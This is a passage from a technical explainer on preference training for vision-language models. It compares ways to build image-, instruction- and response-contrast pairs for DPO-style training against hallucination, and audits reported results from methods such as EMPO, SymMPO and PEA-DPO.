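4. CLIP checks whether the edit worked.

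Removal is meant to discourage the model from mentioning objects that aren't there. For replacement, Wu and colleagues choose wrong objects that appear frequently, to counter the model's tendency to name things that usually occur together. In the planes example, EMPO could erase one plane or turn it into a bird. Either change makes "There are four planes" false and leaves most of the photograph unchanged.

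The prompt that Wu and colleagues print for identifying objects has two flaws. It specifies about 50% of the objects in some places and 30% in others. It also includes an instruction to GPT-4o-mini not to replace anything crucial for understanding the text. If the question is about planes, the editor could therefore change a cloud instead, which would leave the answer true. For image-contrast pairs, the editor should change something that the answer depends on.

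Using a language model to name the objects costs about $0.002 per image, or about $35 for the full set of 17,332 images. Generating the edited images took 4 to 6 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Object editing is therefore affordable, though far slower than cropping.

### Similar photographs and generated images

A rejected image can also be another real photograph. SymMPO pairs each image with its nearest neighbour in the dataset, again measured by CLIP, and Re-Align (2025) also retrieves similar images. A neighbour has no editing marks, but the dataset's answer may be true of it too. For example, the closest match to a photograph of four planes could easily be another photograph of four planes.

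Kim and Yoon look for pairs of images with a clear difference, keeping those whose cosine similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without captions and captures fine detail better than CLIP. One pair shows a monarch butterfly on orange flowers, facing left in one image and right in the other. GPT-4o assigns each pair to one of nine kinds of difference, including direction, quantity, colour and text, and people briefly check the choice. GPT-4o then writes a question and a separate answer for each image.

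These answers are new, not taken from an instruction dataset. A developer who wants to keep existing answers could use the same search to find candidate images, but would have to check that each answer is false for its new image, because it would still be true for many close neighbours.

Image generators are a third source. According to SymMPO, V-DPO uses a generative model to repaint key parts of the original picture. OViP also trains on generated images. SymMPO tested a version in which LLaVA-1.5-7B describes the original photograph and FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, draws a new picture from the description. The differences between the two pictures then depend on what the description leaves out or gets wrong and on what the generator adds. If the description correctly mentions four planes and FLUX draws four, the new picture is useless as a rejected image for the question about the planes.

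### When the answer is still true

An image is correctly labelled as rejected only if it fits the answer less well than the original image does. The table shows this test for the answer "There are four planes".

| Rejected image | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Photograph rotated by 45 degrees | Still true |
| Light noise | Still true, and a person can still count the planes |
| Random mask or crop | False or unsupported only if it hides a plane |
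| Black image | Unsupported |
| Photograph of a kitchen | False |
| Two planes erased | False, with little else changed |

If the answer is still true of the changed image, the loss trains the model to assign a lower probability to a true statement. Rotating the image may cause this problem for nearly every pair, except those about direction or position.

Cropping, masking or erasing part of an image can't make the answer "No, there is no car on the road" false, because removing things never adds a car. The pipeline has to insert a car or retrieve an image of a similar road with a car on it. Instruction datasets contain many yes-or-no questions, so a pipeline that only removes objects will produce bad pairs when the correct answer is that an object is absent.

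Long descriptions also cause trouble because most of their sentences can stay true after an edit. Suppose removing one plane from a photograph makes one sentence of a ten-sentence description false. The image-contrast loss lowers the probability of all ten sentences given the edited picture, including the nine that are still true. Short answers about the edited object give a cleaner signal. A developer could also cut the description down to the sentences that the edit affects.

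### When the damage gives the label away

Kim and Yoon argue that models trained with heavily degraded images may learn to detect the damage and ignore the content. This is an easy way to lower the loss. Suppose a model learns to lower the log-probability of every response by 5 whenever part of the image is grey. With $\beta = 0.1$, this gives a margin of 0.5 on every masked pair without the model having to count anything. Test images have no grey patches, so this rule does not help prevent hallucination.

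PEA-DPO's version of the loss may strengthen this incentive. It drops the reference model and pushes the average log-probability per token to be at least 4.5 higher with the original image than with the masked one. Since $e^{4.5}$ is about 90, a typical token must become about 90 times as probable with the original. Words such as "there" and "are" would normally be likely with either image, so the most direct way to reach this gap is to make all ordinary text improbable whenever a mask is present. PEA-DPO gives this loss a weight of only 0.2, which limits its influence but leaves the required gap unchanged.

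Object editing leaves subtler marks, such as a smooth patch where a plane used to be. A person may not notice them, but an image encoder might detect them. One remedy is to edit both images, for example by erasing two planes from the rejected copy and a patch of empty sky from the chosen one. Both would then have similar marks, and only the number of planes would differ. HA-DPO does something similar for text by having GPT-4 rewrite both responses in the same style.

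Real photographs have no editing marks, but they can still differ in quality or source. Kim and Yoon's method handles these differences by using each image in both roles, so the left-facing butterfly is the chosen image for "facing left" and the rejected image for "facing right". A model that simply preferred one photograph would gain on one pair and lose on the other.

### When the rejected image is too different

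Replacing the image with a random photograph from the dataset requires no editing and almost always makes the answer false. However, if the original shows four planes and the replacement shows a kitchen, the model can get a large margin by recognising planes, without learning to count them. DPO then gives the pair little further weight. A copy of the original with two planes erased is a harder comparison, because both images show planes and recognising them is no longer enough.

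A black image is different in another way. It doesn't contradict the answer but provides no evidence at all, so training on it teaches the model to distinguish having an image from having none. Kim and Yoon make use of this distinction. They train the model to rank three conditions for the same response, from best to worst: the matching image, no image, and the contradictory image. With $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's under each condition, the loss is

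$$-\log \left( \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}} \right).$$

The first fraction is the probability that the matching image ranks first, and the second is the probability that having no image ranks above having the contradictory one. In the planes example, a model without an image may still guess "four" from habit. A photograph of two planes should make that guess less likely than it was with no image.

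### What the comparisons found

Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of rejected image: the 0–20% crop that mDPO uses, a 20–50% crop, a random image, and an image altered with the augmentations of MoCo v2. These augmentations, which come from earlier work on image representations, are random crops, colour changes and blurs. They often leave an image's content intact, so they test what happens when the chosen and rejected images are nearly equivalent.

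PEA-DPO provides a more detailed comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its training data come from RLAIF-V and contain about 22,000 response pairs and 13,000 images. Lower is better in every column except the MMHal-Bench score, where higher is better.

| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination (%) | AMBER object-level CHAIR | AMBER, responses with a hallucination (%) |
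|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most damaging 9% mask of 30 | 3.03 | 36 | 1.9 | 10.3 |
| Black image | 2.90 | 41 | 2.4 | 12.3 |
| Random crop | 2.69 | 42 | 2.1 | 11.3 |
| 30% of blocks masked | 2.64 | 42 | 2.8 | 14.1 |
| Rotation by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 46 | 2.6 | 12.5 |

The selected mask came first on every measure, although it hides less than a third as much area as the block masks. Where the mask falls evidently matters more than how much it covers. But the margins over the next best method are small. On MMHal-Bench, the selected mask led to about five fewer hallucinated responses out of 96 than the black image. On AMBER, it led to about ten fewer out of 1,000 than the crop, a difference that could be chance. PEA-DPO also chose the weight of the image loss using its own masks, and another weight might have suited the other images better.

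Training on poor rejected images may be worse than using none. In PEA-DPO's ablation, one model scored 2.81 on MMHal-Bench, with hallucinations in 38% of responses. It scored better than the models trained on crops, block masks or rotations. Its label would usually mean that it was trained without the image loss, but the accompanying text could mean that the model without the image loss is a different one, which scored 2.44. If the usual reading is right, a developer who can't make good rejected images would do better to use only response-contrast pairs.

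Wu and colleagues compared five ways of changing the image: removing an object, replacing it, cropping, adding noise and using a random image. Removing and replacing objects gave lower hallucination rates than the other three, and EMPO uses both. They attribute this to the edited images staying similar in structure to the originals while containing clearly different objects.

SymMPO tested black images, crops with half the original width and height, heavy noise, pictures that FLUX generated from captions, and similar photographs. The last three worked better than black images and crops, but in PEA-DPO's experiment, black images and crops were the strongest of the simple alternatives. EMPO ranked noise, one of SymMPO's best options, below object editing.

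Some of the disagreement may come from how much of the image each crop keeps. SymMPO's keeps exactly a quarter, while the others may keep much more or less. The losses also differ. SymMPO needs a correct answer for the second image, and a black image has no meaningful one. mDPO needs no second answer, and in SymMPO's experiments it did better than SymMPO with black images and worse with all the other kinds. A ranking of image types therefore holds only for the loss used to produce it.

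Kim and Yoon's results suggest that adding cropped images helps little when the response pairs are already good. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on the same 5,000 examples with ordinary DPO, with DPO plus cropped images, and with their full method, JoMPO. The table gives response-level CHAIR on Object HalBench and the percentage of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination.

| Training | 7B Object HalBench | 7B AMBER | 13B Object HalBench | 13B AMBER |
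|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.3 | 26.8 | 36.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO and cropped images | 26.0 | 23.0 | 30.3 | 23.4 |
| JoMPO | 12.3 | 20.8 | 13.0 | 24.1 |

JoMPO more than halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench compared with crops. On AMBER, the 7-billion-parameter model improved only a little, and the larger model did slightly worse than with crops. JoMPO also uses similar photographs, ranks three image conditions and trains on the responses to both photographs, so the comparison supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the better rejected images.

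### Why the normalising terms do not cancel

The image-contrast loss looks like DPO with the image swapped, but the derivation of DPO doesn't support the swap. The normalising term $Z$ depends on the image as well as the instruction, so it cancels only between responses to the same image. With one response and two images, the difference in reward is

$$r(m_w,q,y) - r(m_l,q,y) = u + c, \qquad c = \beta\big[\log Z(m_w,q) - \log Z(m_l,q)\big],$$

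where $u$ is the margin in the image-contrast loss. mDPO and similar methods use $u$ alone, which amounts to assuming that $c$ is 0.

SymMPO's developers work out what this does to training. The reference model and the reward determine $Z$, so $c$ stays the same as the trained model changes. The gradient of the full loss is

$$-\sigma\big(-(u+c)\big)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta},$$

while the usual image-contrast loss has $\sigma(-u)$ in its place. Leaving out $c$ doesn't change the direction in which a single pair moves the model, but it does change how strongly the pair counts. Suppose that $u$ is 0.4. The usual loss gives the pair a weight of 0.40. If $c$ were 1, the correct weight would be 0.20, and if $c$ were −1, it would be 0.65. Over many pairs, these errors can change the overall direction of training.

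Estimating $c$ is impractical. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses drawn from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a reward of 1 contributes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, compared with 1 for a response with a reward of 0. Rare, high-reward responses can therefore dominate the average, and a sample of ordinary size might miss them all.

The simple loss can be defended by shifting the rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses are best for that prompt, so we can choose shifts that make every $Z$ equal 1, and $c$ disappears. The image-contrast loss is then exact for the shifted rewards. It trains the model to raise the answer's probability more with the original image than with the rejected one, which is a reasonable aim in itself. But the loss no longer follows from an assumption about the original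 rewards, which the derivation was meant to compare across the two images.

### How SymMPO restores the cancellation

SymMPO avoids comparing one response across two images. It finds a correct answer for the second image as well, and then compares the two answers on each image separately. With $y$ correct for image $m$ and $y'$ correct for image $m'$, and writing $h(m,y)$ for $\beta \log [\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)]$, the loss is

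$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(m,y)-h(m,y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(h(m',y')-h(m',y)\big).$$

"There are four planes" is preferred to "There are two planes" for the original photograph, and the order is reversed for the copy with two planes erased. Each comparison involves only one image, so the normalising terms cancel as they do in ordinary DPO.

This design also prevents the model from relying on wording. If the model comes to prefer "four" whatever the image shows, the first term falls but the second rises by more. With a margin of 1 in favour of "four" on both images, the two terms are 0.31 and 1.31, for a total of 1.63, compared with 1.39 before training. The loss can fall below its starting value only if the preference differs between the images.

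The extra answers take more work. SymMPO uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B to write a detailed caption for each image and samples several responses from the model to be trained. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then sorts the claims in each response by whether they agree with the caption, and writes the chosen response from the claims that do. Any mistake in the caption can therefore end up in the chosen response. In one published pair, the question is how the people at a dinner table know each other, and the chosen response for the first image is that they are a family, which a photograph can hardly establish.

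The instruction also has to suit both images. General requests such as "Describe the main objects" do, but a question about planes makes little sense if the neighbouring image has none.

SymMPO adds a term that penalises the squared difference between the two margins, on the reasoning that near-identical images should produce preferences of similar strength. The derivation of DPO doesn't require this.

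Mirrored image-contrast pairs come close to the same result. If one pair compares "four" across the two images and another compares "two" in the opposite direction, their missing terms are $c$ and $-c$. Adding the two margins before applying the sigmoid cancels these terms and gives the same sum as SymMPO's two margins. JoMPO applies its ranking loss in both directions but keeps the two losses separate, so its errors have opposite signs but don't cancel exactly.

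### Whether the correction makes a difference

The SymMPO paper compares DPO, mDPO and SymMPO by training LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on the same 21,400 image-instruction pairs, using the same settings. The table also includes SymMPO without the term that equalises the margins. HallusionBench has 1,129 questions about 346 images and tests for both language-driven errors and visual illusions. Lower is better in the first two columns of results and higher in the other two.

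| Training | MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination (%) | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | AMBER F1 | HallusionBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0 | 12.9 | 82.6 | 40.2 |
| mDPO | 50.0 | 19.9 | 86.3 | 42.8 |
| SymMPO without equal margins | 54.2 | 21.1 | 87.3 | 44.5 |
| SymMPO | 42.7 | 19.5 | 87.7 | 44.3 |

The full method beat mDPO on all four measures. But besides the estimate of $c$, it also has second answers, similar photographs and the equal-margins term, any of which could explain the difference. A direct test would add only an estimate of $c$ to mDPO's loss, and none of the runs does this.

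The third row comes closest to isolating a loss whose normalising terms cancel. This version beat mDPO on AMBER and HallusionBench but did worse on MMHal-Bench and Object HalBench, so much of SymMPO's lead on MMHal-Bench depends on a term unrelated to the correction. PEA-DPO also reduced hallucination substantially, using a loss that has no reference model and doesn't follow DPO's derivation. These results give little reason to think that the missing term is a serious practical problem.

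Both methods that use image pairs did worse than ordinary DPO on Object HalBench, where models write detailed descriptions. SymMPO's developers attribute this to their captions, which miss fine details and so introduce errors into the responses. But DPO was trained on responses from the same captions, so the errors alone can't explain the gap. Image-contrast pairs and the terms that keep chosen responses likely may make these errors more harmful, because a false detail shared by two responses no longer cancels out.

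## Changing the instruction, and using all three changes together

A developer can also change the question and keep the image and response the same. Wang and colleagues designed their same-response loss for images but suggested that it could help with other parts of the input. In a pilot study with 200 of POVID's examples, Wu and colleagues found that vision-language models gave the same or nearly the same answer to instructions with conflicting meanings, which was a reason to try the loss on instructions. Seeing the image more clearly won't help a model that says "There are four planes" whether the user asks about planes or boats.

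### What an instruction-contrast pair teaches

With $q_w$ as the original instruction, $q_l$ as the changed one and $m$ as the image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{instr}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q_l)}\right).$$

Suppose the reference model gives "There are four planes" a log-probability of −20 after "How many planes are visible?" and −23 after "How many boats are visible?" If training changes these values to −19 and −28, the margin with $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.1 × [1 − (−5)] = 0.6, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.44. As with image-contrast pairs, the normalising terms may not cancel, because the two prompts differ.

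A language model can learn from the text alone that "planes" doesn't match "boats", so this example doesn't require the image. An instruction-contrast pair can therefore leave the model as reliant on text as before. A shorter answer can make the image necessary. If the answer is just "Four" and the photograph shows four planes and two people, the model needs the photograph to tell that "How many people are visible?" is the wrong question.

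### When the old answer still fits

Changing the question doesn't always make the old answer wrong. The table gives some examples.

| Original question and answer | Changed question | Is the old answer now wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| "How many planes are visible?" "There are four planes." | "How many aircraft can you see?" | No, only the wording has changed |
| "How many planes are visible?" "There are four planes." | "What is in the sky?" | No, if the planes are flying |
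| "How many planes are visible?" "There are four planes." | "How many boats are visible?" | Yes, and the text alone shows it |
| "How many planes are visible?" "Four." | "How many people are visible?" | Yes, unless there are also four people |
| "Is there a car on the road?" "No." | "Is there a truck on the road?" | Only if there is a truck |

The label in the first row is false. Suppose the reference model gives the answer a log-probability of −21 after the question about aircraft, and training lowers it to −26 without changing anything else. The margin is then 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47, as it could for a correct pair, but the model is now less likely to answer correctly when a user says "aircraft" instead of "planes".

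Yes-or-no questions are the riskiest to edit, because any photograph lacks most objects. Suppose an editor replaces the object in each question, and nine in ten of the new objects are absent from the image. An original answer of "Yes" is now wrong 90% of the time, as intended, but an original answer of "No" is still right 90% of the time. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, half of the labels marking the original answer as wrong would be false.

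Expanding the answer to "No, there is no car on the road" solves this problem, since that sentence doesn't answer a question about a truck, but the model can then reject the pair by comparing the nouns. A developer could instead keep the short answer and replace the car in the question with an object that the image's annotations list as present, which makes "No" false.

### How EMPO changes an instruction

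For EMPO, Wu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to change the parts of the instruction that describe the objects they selected for image editing, including the objects' attributes and relations.

At first, these changes lowered the model's performance. Wu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's wording, which differed from that of the original instructions. The same problem had occurred with responses in HA-DPO. Wu and colleagues then used matching rules and word2vec, an older method that represents words as vectors according to the contexts they appear in, to try to ensure that the two instructions had the same syntax but different meanings. For example, "What colour is the car on the left?" could become "What colour is the truck on the left?"

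The paper also includes a prompt that has GPT-4o-mini rephrase the chosen instruction without changing its meaning. Rephrasing both instructions would give them a similar style, but this prompt allows GPT-4o-mini to expand the chosen question slightly for clarity. The prompt for the rejected question doesn't mention expanding it, so length could become a surface cue for which question was chosen. It is unclear whether the final dataset uses the rephrased instructions, since the paper's main description says that the original instructions are kept as the chosen ones.

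Neither rewriting prompt includes the image or the answer, so GPT-4o-mini can't check whether the old answer still fits. Comparing the two questions with word2vec can't show this either. If the car and the truck are both red, "Red" correctly answers a question about the color of either one, however different the words in the two questions are. A more relevant check would be to give a vision-language model the image, the new question and the old answer.

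Wu and colleagues compared edited instructions with instructions taken at random from the training set. The table also shows their result without instruction-contrast pairs. They trained all three models on image-contrast and response-contrast pairs.

| Rejected instruction | Object HalBench, response-level CHAIR | MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 30.9 |
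| Random | 7.61 | 39.9 |
| Edited | 7.16 | 25.6 |

Editing the instructions made little difference on Object HalBench, where 0.45 points is between one and two of the 300 descriptions. On MMHal-Bench, however, the gap between edited and random instructions was about 14 of the 96 answers, and using random instructions gave worse results than using no instruction-contrast pairs.

Object HalBench contains only requests for descriptions, so it hardly tests whether a model can tell one question from another, whereas MMHal-Bench contains specific questions. Swapping in a random instruction may also produce false labels, because many instruction datasets contain a lot of requests to describe the image, and the old answer remains correct when one such request replaces another.

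### Using a changed instruction to get a wrong answer

A changed instruction, much like a noisy image, can also be used just to produce a rejected response. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) does this to train a text-only language model to judge other models' answers. A language model answers a user's instruction, and this answer becomes the chosen response. The model then writes a closely related instruction with a different meaning and answers that one well. This second answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction, which gives a response-contrast pair.

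The rejected response is fluent and complete, with no words swapped in by an editor. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues made such pairs for 20,582 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. They had the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compare each pair up to 15 times and explain its choice. For training, they kept one explanation whose verdict matched the label, and they dropped the pair if no verdict did. After five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. The same model scored 85.6 after training on HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings.

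The filter does little to protect against false labels. Suppose the "wrong" answer is a good answer to the original instruction, and each verdict has only a 10% chance of matching the false label. The chance that at least one of 15 verdicts matches is $1-0.9^{15}$, or about 79%, so most such pairs would stay in the data.

Changing the instruction can produce a rejected answer that is still true of the image. For example, "How many planes are visible?" might become "How many planes are on the left?", with the answer "There are two planes on the left." Rejecting that answer to the original question may teach the model to answer the question it was asked, but not to avoid hallucination. A developer who wants rejected answers with visual errors still needs edited answers or answers that the model gives when it can't see the image properly.

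### Changes that keep the meaning

If a change leaves the meaning of the question intact, the model should give the same answer as before. Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to satellite and aerial images in *RemoteShield*. They took about 20,000 examples from GeoChat-Instruct, an instruction dataset for such images, and used the language model Qwen3.5-27B to rewrite each question as casual speech, a long-winded request, clipped notes or the words of someone in a particular role or under pressure. They added artificial cloud and fog to the images. They checked all the rewritten questions by hand, because the dataset's answer could be wrong if a question's meaning had changed.

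The preference pairs come from the model's own answers:

1. Qwen3-VL-8B answers several times with the original inputs, with only the image changed, with only the question changed, and with both changed.
2. A script scores the answers against the dataset's answer.
3. The best answer becomes the chosen response and the worst becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains on this pair twice, once with the original inputs and once with both changed.

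A wrong count can earn partial credit. If the reference is four planes, an answer of five scores $e^{-0.75}$, or about 0.47, and an answer of seven scores 0. Both training examples are response-contrast pairs, and the changed question is never used as a rejected item.

Min and colleagues ran their ablations on visual grounding, in which the model draws a box around the object a user describes. With both the image and the question changed, accuracy rose from 49.35% before training to 64.40%. Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of original and changed inputs gave 48.20%, and fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gave 58.20%, so the rejected responses evidently helped. But accuracy on the original inputs rose by almost as much, from 53.95% to 68.50%, so most of the gain came from better grounding in general rather than resistance to fog or informal wording. None of these ablations changes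 only the questions, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from rewriting them.

*TARS* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) changes questions automatically during DPO training. It uses CLIP to find the words least related to the image, masks or replaces them, and keeps the same two responses. It describes the replacements as synonyms in its main description but as random words from the vocabulary in its implementation details. Even masking can change a question's meaning. For example, "not" has little to do with the content of any picture, but masking it in "How many planes are not on the ground?" reverses the question.

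The method still helped LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, where 13.2% of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 26.4% under ordinary DPO. The figure was 18.5% without the CLIP selection and an extra loss on the model's internal representations. Altering the question may simply make it harder for the model to memorise the training pairs. On Object HalBench, the response-level hallucination rate fell only from 14.0% to 12.0%.

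### Combining the three kinds of pair

EMPO adds the losses for the three kinds of pair, with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EMPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{instr}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{response}} .$$

In the planes example, the chosen side is always the original photograph, the original question and "There are four planes". One rejected side has the photograph with two planes erased, another has the question about boats, and the third has the answer "There are six planes". Raising the probability of the original answer given the original inputs reduces all three losses, so training on all three pairs pushes that probability up more strongly than training on response-contrast pairs alone.

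Wu and colleagues also give more weight to the tokens that name key objects. With $E$ as the set of these tokens, they replace the usual log-probability of a response with

$$\alpha \sum_{i \in E} \log p_i + (1-\alpha) \sum_{i \notin E} \log p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the image, the instruction and the preceding text. They use $\alpha = 0.7$, which makes a key token count about 2.3 times as much as any other. The editing step has already located these tokens, so the weighting needs no extra annotation. HALVA goes further in the same direction, because its contrastive loss compares only the replaced phrases.

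Without the weighting, response-level CHAIR rose only from 7.16 to 7.45, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 25.6% to 28.1%. Part of this difference could come from a change in scale. If one token in ten names a key object, the average weight is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34, so the margin is much smaller than in ordinary DPO, as if $\beta$ were lower. A comparison with $\beta$ adjusted to match would show whether emphasising the objects itself helps.

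Another way to combine the changes is to make several in one pair. *MCM-DPO* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) does this for alt-text, the short image descriptions that blind and low-vision people use online. The model receives an image and the text of its social media post. The rejected post text comes from another, randomly chosen post. Three of the losses use pairs in which one item changes (the image, the post text or the response), three use pairs in which two change, and one uses pairs in which all three change. The losses with more than one change have smaller weights.

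Removing the loss with all three changes lowered the score on CIDEr, which measures similarity to alt-text written by people, from 208.0 to 165.2, the largest drop from removing any one group of losses. One might have expected this loss to add little, because the model needs to use only one of the three differences and could learn from the wording of the response alone.

Inconsistencies in the ablation make this hard to interpret. With only the all-changed loss, the score was 193.7. Adding response-contrast and image-contrast losses lowered it to 163.5, and then adding a loss for the post text raised it to 194.7. Fu and colleagues conclude that pairs with different post text are crucial, but the 30-point drop from adding the other two losses is strange. The run that scored 194.7 also has identical results on all four measures to a run elsewhere in the paper that used random rejected images,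 so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

### What each kind of pair adds in EMPO

Wu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on data from RLAIF-V, leaving out one kind of pair at a time. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Training | Object HalBench, response-level CHAIR | MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 19.13 | 36.6 |
| EMPO | 7.16 | 25.6 |
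| EMPO without image-contrast pairs | 10.8 | 34.4 |
| EMPO without instruction-contrast pairs | 8.5 | 30.9 |
| EMPO without response-contrast pairs | 11.2 | 32.1 |

Instruction-contrast pairs contribute the least on both benchmarks. Removing them raises response-level CHAIR by 1.3 points, compared with 3.6 for image-contrast pairs and 4.0 for response-contrast pairs. The paper's text gives increases in hallucination of 22.9% for removing the image pairs, 9.5% for the instruction pairs and 11.9% for the response pairs, but these figures match neither the percentage-point changes nor the relative changes calculated from the table.

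Surprisingly, the model in the last row hallucinated much less than the model trained with plain DPO, even though it never trained on a wrong answer and plain DPO uses only pairs of right and wrong answers. Either image-contrast and instruction-contrast pairs are very effective, or the DPO baseline is weak.

RLAIF-V's published model suggests that the plain DPO baseline is weak. It also starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B and uses only response-contrast pairs, but it scores 8.5 on response-level CHAIR and 29.2% on MMHal-Bench. EMPO without instruction-contrast pairs does no better. Full EMPO beats RLAIF-V's model by 1.3 points on Object HalBench and 3.6 on MMHal-Bench, which is modest compared with its lead over plain DPO.

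### The claim of an 85.9% reduction

Wu and colleagues write that EMPO reduces hallucination on Object HalBench by 85.9% compared with DPO, but their own results show a reduction of about 63%, from 19.13 with plain DPO to 7.16 with EMPO. The claimed figure is close to the 86.3% reduction from LLaVA-1.5-7B's score of 52.3 before any preference training. The exact figure comes from using the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA's score of 50.7 as the starting point, although they trained the smaller model with EMPO.

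The claim for MMHal-Bench has a similar problem. Wu and colleagues report a 49.8% reduction compared with DPO, but the fall from 36.6% to 25.6% is a reduction of about 30%.

These results also come from RLAIF-V's data, in which a stronger vision-language model ranked responses from LLaVA-1.5. POVID's data comes from LLaVA-Instruct, so the results for it are more relevant to anyone starting from an ordinary instruction dataset. With that data, EMPO scored 38.1 on response-level CHAIR, 22% lower than DPO's 48.9. POVID's published model scores 40.4 in the same comparison, and its F1 on AMBER, 87.4, is slightly higher than EMPO's 87.1. EMPO did better on MMHal-Bench, with hallucinations in 49.1% of responses, compared with 56.2% for POVID's model.

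Wu and colleagues present the gap between 38.1 and 7.16 as a comparison of ways to make rejected responses, but any of several other differences between the two datasets could explain much of it. The POVID data has 17,332 entries, while the RLAIF-V data has 81,342. The prompts also differ, because RLAIF-V's come from seven sources. The rejected responses in the POVID data are a model's answers to altered images and instructions, whereas in the RLAIF-V data a judge ranked two of LLaVA's answers to the original inputs, so the chosen response is LLaVA's own too.

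EMPO training reduced hallucination, but it also lowered the score on the perception tasks of MME, a test of general visual ability, from 1,496.7 to 1,389.8. Plain DPO lowered it further, to 1,356.7.

### Other tests of instruction-contrast pairs

Few experiments isolate what instruction-contrast pairs do for a vision-language model. EMPO's ablation tests them on one model from 2023 and one dataset, and the method's developers ran it. Fu and colleagues vary the text of a post rather than a question. In June 2025, *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* still described existing multimodal methods as typically having two components, one for responses and one for images.

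The clearest evidence comes from text-only models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, wanted models to follow instructions with many constraints, such as a required format or style. They take two instructions, $q_1$ and $q_2$, that differ slightly, with a correct response to each, $y_1$ and $y_2$. With $h(q,y)$ as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, their loss simplifies to

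$$-\log \sigma\big(h(q_1,y_1)+h(q_2,y_2)-h(q_1,y_2)-h(q_2,y_1)\big).$$

Each instruction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the normalising terms cancel. As with SymMPO's loss, a general bias towards one answer can't reduce this one.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained each of two models with instruction-contrast pairs, with response-contrast pairs, and with both, using the same data each time. The table averages the eight scores they report on four instruction-following benchmarks, where higher is better.

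| Pairs used | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Response-contrast only | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| Instruction-contrast only | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| Both | 66.7 | 72.0 |

Instruction-contrast pairs worked about as well as response-contrast pairs, and using both scored 1.3 to 1.5 points higher than the better of the two alone. The benchmarks measure instruction following, which these pairs train directly, so the gain may not extend to hallucination about images.

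The same design would suit many open instruction datasets, because they often have several questions about one photograph. If the answer to one question is "Four" and the answer to another is "Two", each can serve as the wrong answer to the other question. Nobody has to rewrite the questions or answers. A developer would still have to check that each swapped answer is wrong, since two different answers can both be acceptable for the same question.

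## Auditing the pairs before training

Training on bad pairs can look successful, because the loss falls whether a model learns to check the image or to recognise the editing. A developer can catch many faults beforehand by checking the pairs in this order:

1. Compare the length and wording of the two items, and try to predict the label without the image.
2. Remove duplicates, and use a short trial run to check that the chosen responses aren't becoming less likely.
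3. Have people compare a random sample of pairs with the images to find false labels.
4. Weigh the cost of further checking against the cost of making new pairs.

### Differences in length and wording

Wadhawan and colleagues compared VaPR with four other preference datasets, including CSR, in which a vision-language model generates and scores its own responses. The table gives the average difference in length between the two responses in a pair, and the average number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the rejected response is longer.

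| Dataset | Length difference (tokens) | Word edits | Rejected response longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 3 | 6 | 79 |
| RLAIF-V | 15 | 62 | 55 |
| POVID | 16 | 30 | 76 |
| HA-DPO | 18 | 49 | 59 |
| CSR | 27 | 97 | 62 |

The chosen and rejected responses in VaPR's pairs are by far the most alike, as expected from light editing. But VaPR also has the most consistent difference in length. Always picking the shorter response would be right for 79% of its pairs, compared with 55% of RLAIF-V's. The 79% may include ties, because the shares of longer and shorter rejected responses add up to 100% even though some pairs, such as "There are four planes" and "There are six planes", are equally long.

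The size of the length difference matters too, because DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response. If training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.1, the total for a longer response falls further than the total for a shorter one. When VaPR's rejected response is longer, it has about one extra token, which adds only 0.01 to the margin with $\beta = 0.1$. POVID's longer rejected responses have about 13 extra tokens, which add 0.13 even if the model learns nothing about images.

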